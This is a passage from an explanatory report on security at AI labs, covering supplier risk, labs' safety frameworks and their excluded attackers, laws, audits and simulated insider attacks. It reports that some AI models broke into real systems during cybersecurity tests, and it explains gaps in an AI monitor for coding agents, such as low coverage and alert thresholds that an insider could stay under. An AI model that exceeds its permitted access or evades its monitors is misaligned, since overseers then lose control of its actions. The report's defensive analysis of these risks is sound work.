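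| Login service | $200,000 | Sign in as almost any employee | Highest |
| Free image library | Nothing | Run code on servers that accept uploads | High |
| Meeting-notes tool | $20,000 | Read research discussions and impersonate a trusted app | High |
| Website analytics | $100,000 | Learn who the customers are and deceive them | Medium |
| Caterer | $6 million | Enter the kitchen and see who eats there | Low |

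Alder's payment records show 40 suppliers but omit free software, so it needs a separate list of software packages. It also needs a list of the applications that employees have connected to chat, email and calendars, which the administrators of those services can usually export. This list often includes forgotten free trials.

A close review of one supplier might take 60 hours, so reviewing all 40 this way would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of one person's work. If Alder instead spends 60 hours on each of the top six, ten hours on each of the next 14 and one hour on each of the rest, the total falls to 520 hours. Alder should review a supplier again whenever the supplier's access grows, because a tool that at first could read only one team's calendar may now read everyone's.

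Alder could also use fewer suppliers, which lowers the chance that at least one is compromised. But if one company provides the login service, email, chat and laptop security software, a single break-in at that company may expose all four.

### A meeting-notes tool, permission by permission

Suppose a team at Alder wants a tool that joins video calls, writes a transcript and posts a summary. During installation, an employee sees a list of requested permissions and a button marked "Allow". Alder's security team goes through the list first:

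| What the tool asks for | What a thief at the supplier could do | What Alder allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read every calendar | Learn who works together and when executives meet | Only meetings to which someone invites the tool |
| Read every chat channel | Search years of messages for plans and passwords | Nothing |
| Post in any channel | Send staff a harmful link from an app they trust | Posts in one channel, with links removed |
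| Record every meeting automatically | Collect research plans | Recording when the host turns it on, and never in closed projects |
| Keep recordings indefinitely | Steal years of conversations at once | Deletion after 30 days |

If the tool recorded 200 meetings a week and kept everything, a thief would find 20,800 transcripts after two years. If it recorded only 60 permitted meetings a week and deleted each transcript after 30 days, the thief would find about 260. The thief would still learn something from them, and someone who had access to the supplier for a year could copy each new transcript before it was deleted.

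Some tools offer no permission narrower than "read all channels". Alder can connect such a tool to a separate workspace that contains no research, or choose another product. It should also turn off the setting that lets any employee approve a new connection without review.

The notes tool may send each transcript to a supplier's AI model for the summary, and that supplier could be one of Alder's rivals. A customer's own notes tool may also join the call. Alder can remove an unfamiliar participant, but it cannot see a program that records the sound on the customer's laptop.

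### What to put in the contract

European law requires a company that handles personal data for another to report a breach "without undue delay", but sets no fixed deadline for doing so. It also doesn't cover other secrets, such as a training method. Alder could require suppliers to report a suspected breach within 24 hours and send a copy of the affected records within three days. With such terms, OpenAI might have received the affected records from Mixpanel nearly two weeks earlier.

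The supplier has to notify Alder before it is sure what happened. A supplier that fears losing the customer will be tempted to wait until it is certain, so Alder could promise not to end a contract merely because an early warning turns out to be false.

The contract can require the supplier to give Alder a current list of its subcontractors and 30 days' notice before a new one gets access to Alder's data, allow Alder to object, and hold subcontractors at every level to the same security terms. It should also require the supplier to delete Alder's data when the contract ends, give Alder access to the logs of its account, and let Alder's testers examine the connection between the two companies.

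Alder has little power to enforce some of these terms. A start-up that loses its biggest customer's secrets may be unable to pay damages, and the largest software companies often refuse to change their standard terms. Alder has more control over what it sends to either kind of supplier than over the supplier's promises.

### Why questionnaires and certificates prove little

Companies commonly send each supplier a long questionnaire about encryption, passwords and training. The supplier assesses itself, and often a salesperson copies the answers it gave the previous customer. Suppliers also have a commercial incentive to answer yes to questions such as "Do you install security updates promptly?", whether or not they do.

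A certificate is somewhat better because an outside auditor has checked something. For SOC 2, a common American report, the auditor examines controls that the supplier describes, within boundaries the supplier sets. One version covers a single date, while a more demanding one covers a period of months. Neither guarantees that nobody can break in, and the auditor may not have examined the product a lab is buying. The certificate also does little to help a lab identify careful suppliers if nearly every supplier to large companies has one.

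Neither document covers the lab's own side of a connection. Even a perfect audit of Discourse would not have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system. Irregular and Anthropic could both have filled in a form honestly and still misunderstood each other about internet access in the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic has since promised "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on", according to the trade publication Capacity.

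A lab learns more from evidence that is hard to fake than from certificates and questionnaires. It can name a recent serious flaw and ask for the date the supplier installed the fix. It can ask the supplier to delete a test account, then check whether the account still works. With the supplier's permission, it can pay someone to attack the most important connections. Certificates are still a cheap way to rule out a supplier that has done nothing about security, and a false answer on a questionnaire may help the lab in court.

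### Practising the cut-off

When Anthropic disabled the software that Cathedral had exploited, staff presumably had to manage without it until the fix arrived. A lab can rehearse losing a tool to find out how hard that would be. For the notes tool, Alder would cancel its tokens, remove it from chat, block its web address, and search the logs for anything it had opened in recent weeks. The tool's token may still work after an employee's password is cancelled, so the rehearsal should include trying the old token.

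Suppose the first attempt takes Alder three hours because the only person with permission to remove applications is on a flight. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy 135 gigabytes in that time, far more than all of Alder's transcripts take up. If a second administrator can do the job in ten minutes, the thief could copy only 7.5 gigabytes. That may still be enough for every transcript, so removing the tool quickly helps most when the lab has also limited how fast it can read data.

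Some suppliers are much harder to drop. If attackers are reading messages on the chat service, Alder's staff need another way to talk, or the attackers will read the plan for removing them. Alder should set this up beforehand, with accounts that do not depend on the usual login service. Leaving a cloud operator could take months, because few others have enough suitable processors to spare. Keeping a copy of the weights with a second operator would let Alder restart sooner, but it would also give that operator's administrators and technicians a chance to reach the weights.

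## How a board, regulator or customer can judge a lab's controls

Alder's security team can measure how long it takes to drop a supplier, but its board members, regulators and customers mostly have to rely on what the team tells them. Real labs publish safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage severe risks, and some also publish regular risk reports. The most useful passages in these documents are often the ones that list the attackers a lab does not claim to stop.

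### Anthropic's exclusions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the company's ASL-3 protections, a stronger set of safeguards for its more capable models. They aim to protect the weights against most attackers. Anthropic puts three groups "explicitly out of scope":

- "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", for example through "novel attack chains or insider compromise";
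- about ten other groups with the resources of a state and the skill to exploit unknown software flaws;
- "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights".

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by permissions, not skill. The definition includes a new engineer who can request an hour's access but not a skilled hacker in the sales department. The promise therefore covers the insiders who would find it hardest to steal the weights. At Alder, the promise would exclude all 50 employees who can copy the newest model, the 8 administrators, and anyone else who can request access.

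According to Anthropic's update log (2026), the exclusion at first covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened it on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model with ASL-3 protections. The change, which Anthropic called a minor revision, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working with a state.

Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights private, but if one employee published them, anyone with enough computing power could run the model unguarded.

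Anthropic made a larger change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 8 July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

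Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter about insiders than its own plans. It thinks that once AI can automate AI research, every frontier lab should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the most access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Its recommended controls apply to employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models. The search could catch an insider, but possibly only after they had taken the weights.

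According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept the exclusions in its August 2026 risk report and said that no frontier developer yet meets the higher standard. It also expects the problem to get harder, because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as labs make it more difficult to misuse or copy a model through its public service.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has no similar list of exclusions. It requires safeguards to withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)", as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The framework's security controls include least privilege, supply-chain security and independent audits. But OpenAI does not grade these actors as RAND does, so an outsider cannot tell whether it means a careless contractor or an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service.

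Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels, recommending SL2 for models that reach any of several dangerous abilities, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. Because RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, securing a model at that level does not imply that it is protected against Google's own staff.

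| Lab | Insiders | Suppliers | What to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covers those who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Includes supply-chain attacks among six categories of attack | Everyone the exclusion leaves out |
| OpenAI | Covers malicious actors inside the company, without grading them | Includes supply-chain security among its controls | How capable an attacker the controls are meant to stop |
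| Google DeepMind | Depends on the RAND level | Depends on the RAND level | Which models are at SL2 |

Anthropic's promises look the weakest in this table partly because Anthropic is the most open about their limits. A customer should not conclude that the other two labs are better at stopping a spy among their employees.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on staff. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Signatories must define which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. The measures in an appendix include background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, training in recognising insider threats, and checks of training data for tampering. The appendix also covers sabotage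 by AI models. The code covers suppliers such as chat services, and the theft of training methods, in much less detail.

The code is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's exclusion of insiders who can get access to the weights. Anthropic says it will use separate documents where the law requires more than its policy does, so a regulator should ask to see them.

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". This wording covers staff and could cover a supplier's technicians, but the requirement protects only the weights. Developers must also describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, and send summaries of their assessments to the state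 every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for these controls. A lab with a weak plan complies as long as it follows the plan. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so an employee could sell a model to a foreign government without triggering a report. The European code, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

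New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on frameworks and internal use are almost identical to California's, so it also focuses on weights. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to the trade news site The Paypers.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors check only whether a lab follows its own framework, the audits won't cover any attacker that the framework excludes.

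American defence procurement may end up with the broadest rule. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to include that framework in its contracts. The framework must address insider threats, supply-chain risks, theft and tampering. It will bind only companies that sell to the department, and its strength will depend on the wording of the contracts.

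### A confidential report on insiders

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published in April 2026, proposes how to fill in what these laws leave vague. Labs would send regulators a report on the risks of their internal models, with the evidence about insiders in a separate confidential annex. A lab would write a new report when it started using a substantially riskier model internally, and would have 14 days to update an existing report if events undermined that report's argument. Otherwise it would report every three months.

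The annex would cover three things:

- **Means:** how much an internal model would help an insider cause harm, compared with models that anyone can use.
- **Motive:** how the lab vets people, how often they break security rules, and how many it has flagged as a concern.
- **Opportunity:** how many people have each kind of access, how the lab monitors them, and what happened when testers played the part of an insider.

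Labs would also have to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. Without that explanation, a regulator could not tell whether a lab had deliberately left evidence out or never looked for it.

The proposal's treatment of motive is weak because it counts a low number of flagged people as evidence of safety, and a lab that never looks for insiders will flag nobody. Suppose Alder flags one real insider in a year. If its monitoring catches half of all insiders, there were probably about two, but if it catches one in 20, there were probably about 20. The number of flags means little unless the regulator also knows the detection rate, and the best way to estimate that is to plant test cases.

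The annex is also limited to harm that insiders do through internal models, including stealing or altering them. A regulator would learn little from it about a researcher who sells a training method, or about a meeting-notes supplier that holds four years of transcripts. The regulator would also need someone who can judge the evidence, as the proposal acknowledges.

### Auditing the whole company

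A regulator who reads a lab's report still has to take the lab's word for much of it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors check labs' claims using non-public information. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole.

For example, an auditor who tested the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons might have found them strong on the public product. But for eleven months Anthropic ran its human feedback platforms with those filters off, and contractors there had about 133 million exchanges with the models, The Next Web reported. ai.rud.is adds that the same setting also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

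A high detection rate can mislead when a monitor checks only some of the activity. In February, Anthropic reported that its AI monitor for staff's coding agents caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. For most employees, however, the monitor ran on as little as 10% of the agents' code edits and commands. At that coverage, if it had judged each action separately, it would have caught about 9% of isolated bad actions (0.91 × 0.10). The true figure was higher because the monitor also read the earlier steps of a task, but it was still well below 91%. By August, according to ai.rud.is, some kinds of internal traffic had full coverage, while others had 0.2%.

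Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier AI, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which they want the leading labs to reach soon, the auditor has more access and examines the company more broadly. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, so an auditor might not detect that a lab was deliberately misleading it.

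They also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. At Alder, a finding that 64 people could access the weights might lapse when the lab moves to a new cloud operator.

Auditors need to be independent as well as thorough, which is difficult when the lab pays them. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial stake in the company and gives them access to everything it can legally share. But the policy requires such a review only when a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, can also ask for a review, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report. A separate outside review about once a year checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its controls work.

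Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked better audit methods seventh in importance and standards for simulated attacks second in cost-effectiveness. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and simulated attacks and helped design the expert interviews and workshop. They disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The case for audits doesn't depend on the ranking, but a lab should be careful about buying an audit from a company that also builds its tests.

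### Publishing enough without helping an attacker

A lab that describes its defences in detail shows attackers where to look for gaps, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its defences are strong. The August report, for example, lists ten security controls, but Anthropic has redacted its caveats on six of them without revealing which six, according to ai.rud.is. Readers can see that the lab limits how fast data leaves its network, but not whether that limit has an exception.

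Anthropic has a good reason to redact weaknesses it hasn't fixed. It also wants to keep the details out of search engines and training data, where its own models might learn them. But a company with embarrassingly bad controls would make the same redactions.

A lab could publish far more about controls that still work when an attacker knows about them. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed this standard for codes in 1883, arguing that a code should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Two-person approval meets the standard, since a thief who knows about it still needs a second person. But if a lab reveals that an alert goes off at 500 documents, an insider can stop at 499.

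It could also give different readers different amounts of detail:

| Information | Public | Regulator or auditor, in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the lab does not claim to stop | Full list | Full list, with reasons |
| People who can copy the weights | A range, such as 50 to 100 | Exact numbers for each kind of access |
| Simulated attacks | How many, and how many succeeded | Methods used and weaknesses still open |
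| Weaknesses already fixed | A description after the repair | The same, with dates |
| Alert thresholds | Nothing | Readable only at the lab |

Sharing a confidential report with more employees increases the risk that a compromised employee will see it. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share its unredacted risk reports with all regular staff and instead promised to share them with at least 200 employees. If each of the 200 has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, there is an 18% chance that at least one will be. Cutting the group to 20 would lower this to 2%, but fewer people could then notice if the public version was misleading. Anthropic relies on employees to raise such concerns, so it has a reason to accept some of the risk.

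Legislators don't always get full answers either. In a follow-up letter about the cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that the company had left questions unanswered. Anthropic did disclose in its reply that one break-in, in April 2026, went unnoticed for about three months. It began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These details help outsiders judge Anthropic's monitoring, and publishing them gave attackers very little useful information.

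### What a simulated attack can show

A simulated attack gives a board evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's description of the controls. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to simulate insider threats and attacks through its software suppliers, and to plant fake model weights as bait. It does not appear to have published the results of such exercises. But it has let outsiders test its monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

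Alder could run an insider test like this:

1. A board member approves the exercise, and only a few people know about it.
2. A tester receives an ordinary engineer's account and laptop, with the permissions that job normally has.
3. The tester tries to get two harmless files out of the lab: a large dummy weights file and a one-page note marked as a training secret.
4. An observer records which attempts worked, when the first alert appeared, when a person read it, and when the tester lost access.
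5. Alder fixes what failed and runs the test again with a different tester.

Suppose that in a test the network blocks the weights file, but a tester gets a note containing a short secret out within an hour. An alert appears three hours later, and somebody reads it the next morning. The board has learned that the limit on large transfers works, but that short secrets can be stolen and alerts can go unread overnight.

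Before testing a supplier, Alder would get the supplier's consent. A tester could use the meeting-notes tool's access token as a thief would, to see which channels and calendars it opens. Another tester could phone the outside help desk and ask for a password reset in an employee's name.

A successful test attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the controls work. If real attacks of a certain kind succeed with probability q, the chance that n independent test attacks all fail is (1 − q)^n. If q were 26%, ten test attacks would all fail about 5% of the time, so ten failures cannot rule out a success rate of about one in four. Fifty failures in a row would lower that limit to about 6%. These figures assume that the tests resemble real attacks, but a tester with three weeks can do much less than a spy with three years. The tests also cannot show whether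 a particular employee would accept a bribe.

### Questions to ask

Some figures are easy to present in a flattering way. If Alder revokes 19 accounts in five minutes each but takes three days to revoke the twentieth, the median time is five minutes and the average is almost four hours, but the attacker may be using the twentieth account. A board should therefore ask for the slowest time as well. Similarly, Alder could test half of its 40 suppliers and still miss the cloud operator and the login service, so the share of high-access suppliers tested is more useful than the share of all suppliers tested.

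| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of a paper control |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers do you not claim to stop? | A list with definitions, and every change since the last version | Praise for the lab's security, with no attackers named |
| How many people can copy the weights or read the main training methods? | Counts from login systems, including administrators, contractors and suppliers' staff | A count of job titles, or of employees only |
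| How long does it take to revoke access? | The median and slowest times from unannounced drills, some of them at night | A target in a policy that nobody has timed |
| What share of high-access suppliers have you tested? | Dates, methods and faults found for each supplier | The share that returned a questionnaire |
| How often do approvers refuse a request? | Refusals, and results from planted requests that they should refuse | No refusals and no planted requests |
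| How much activity does your monitoring cover, and how much misuse does it catch? | Coverage for each system, and the detection rate for planted cases | Complete logs that nobody reads |
| Who discovered your last five incidents? | The date each began, the date of discovery and who found it | Outsiders or luck in most cases |
| What happened in the last simulated insider attack? | A full timeline, the repairs and the result of a second test | A test that left out the people with the most access |
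| Can executives bypass the controls? | A test with an executive's account, and a count of emergency access | Assurances that exceptions are rare, with no count |
| Who tells the board when a control fails? | Private meetings between the board and the testers, and a protected channel for staff | Only management's summaries reach the board |

The board is entitled to all of this evidence, and should read some of the raw records itself because the executives who summarise them may also be responsible for any failures they reveal. A regulator can ask for as much as its legal powers allow. A customer with a small contract has little leverage, but can ask which attackers the lab does not claim to stop and who discovered its last five incidents. A lab can answer both questions without revealing how its defences work, so a refusal is a bad sign.
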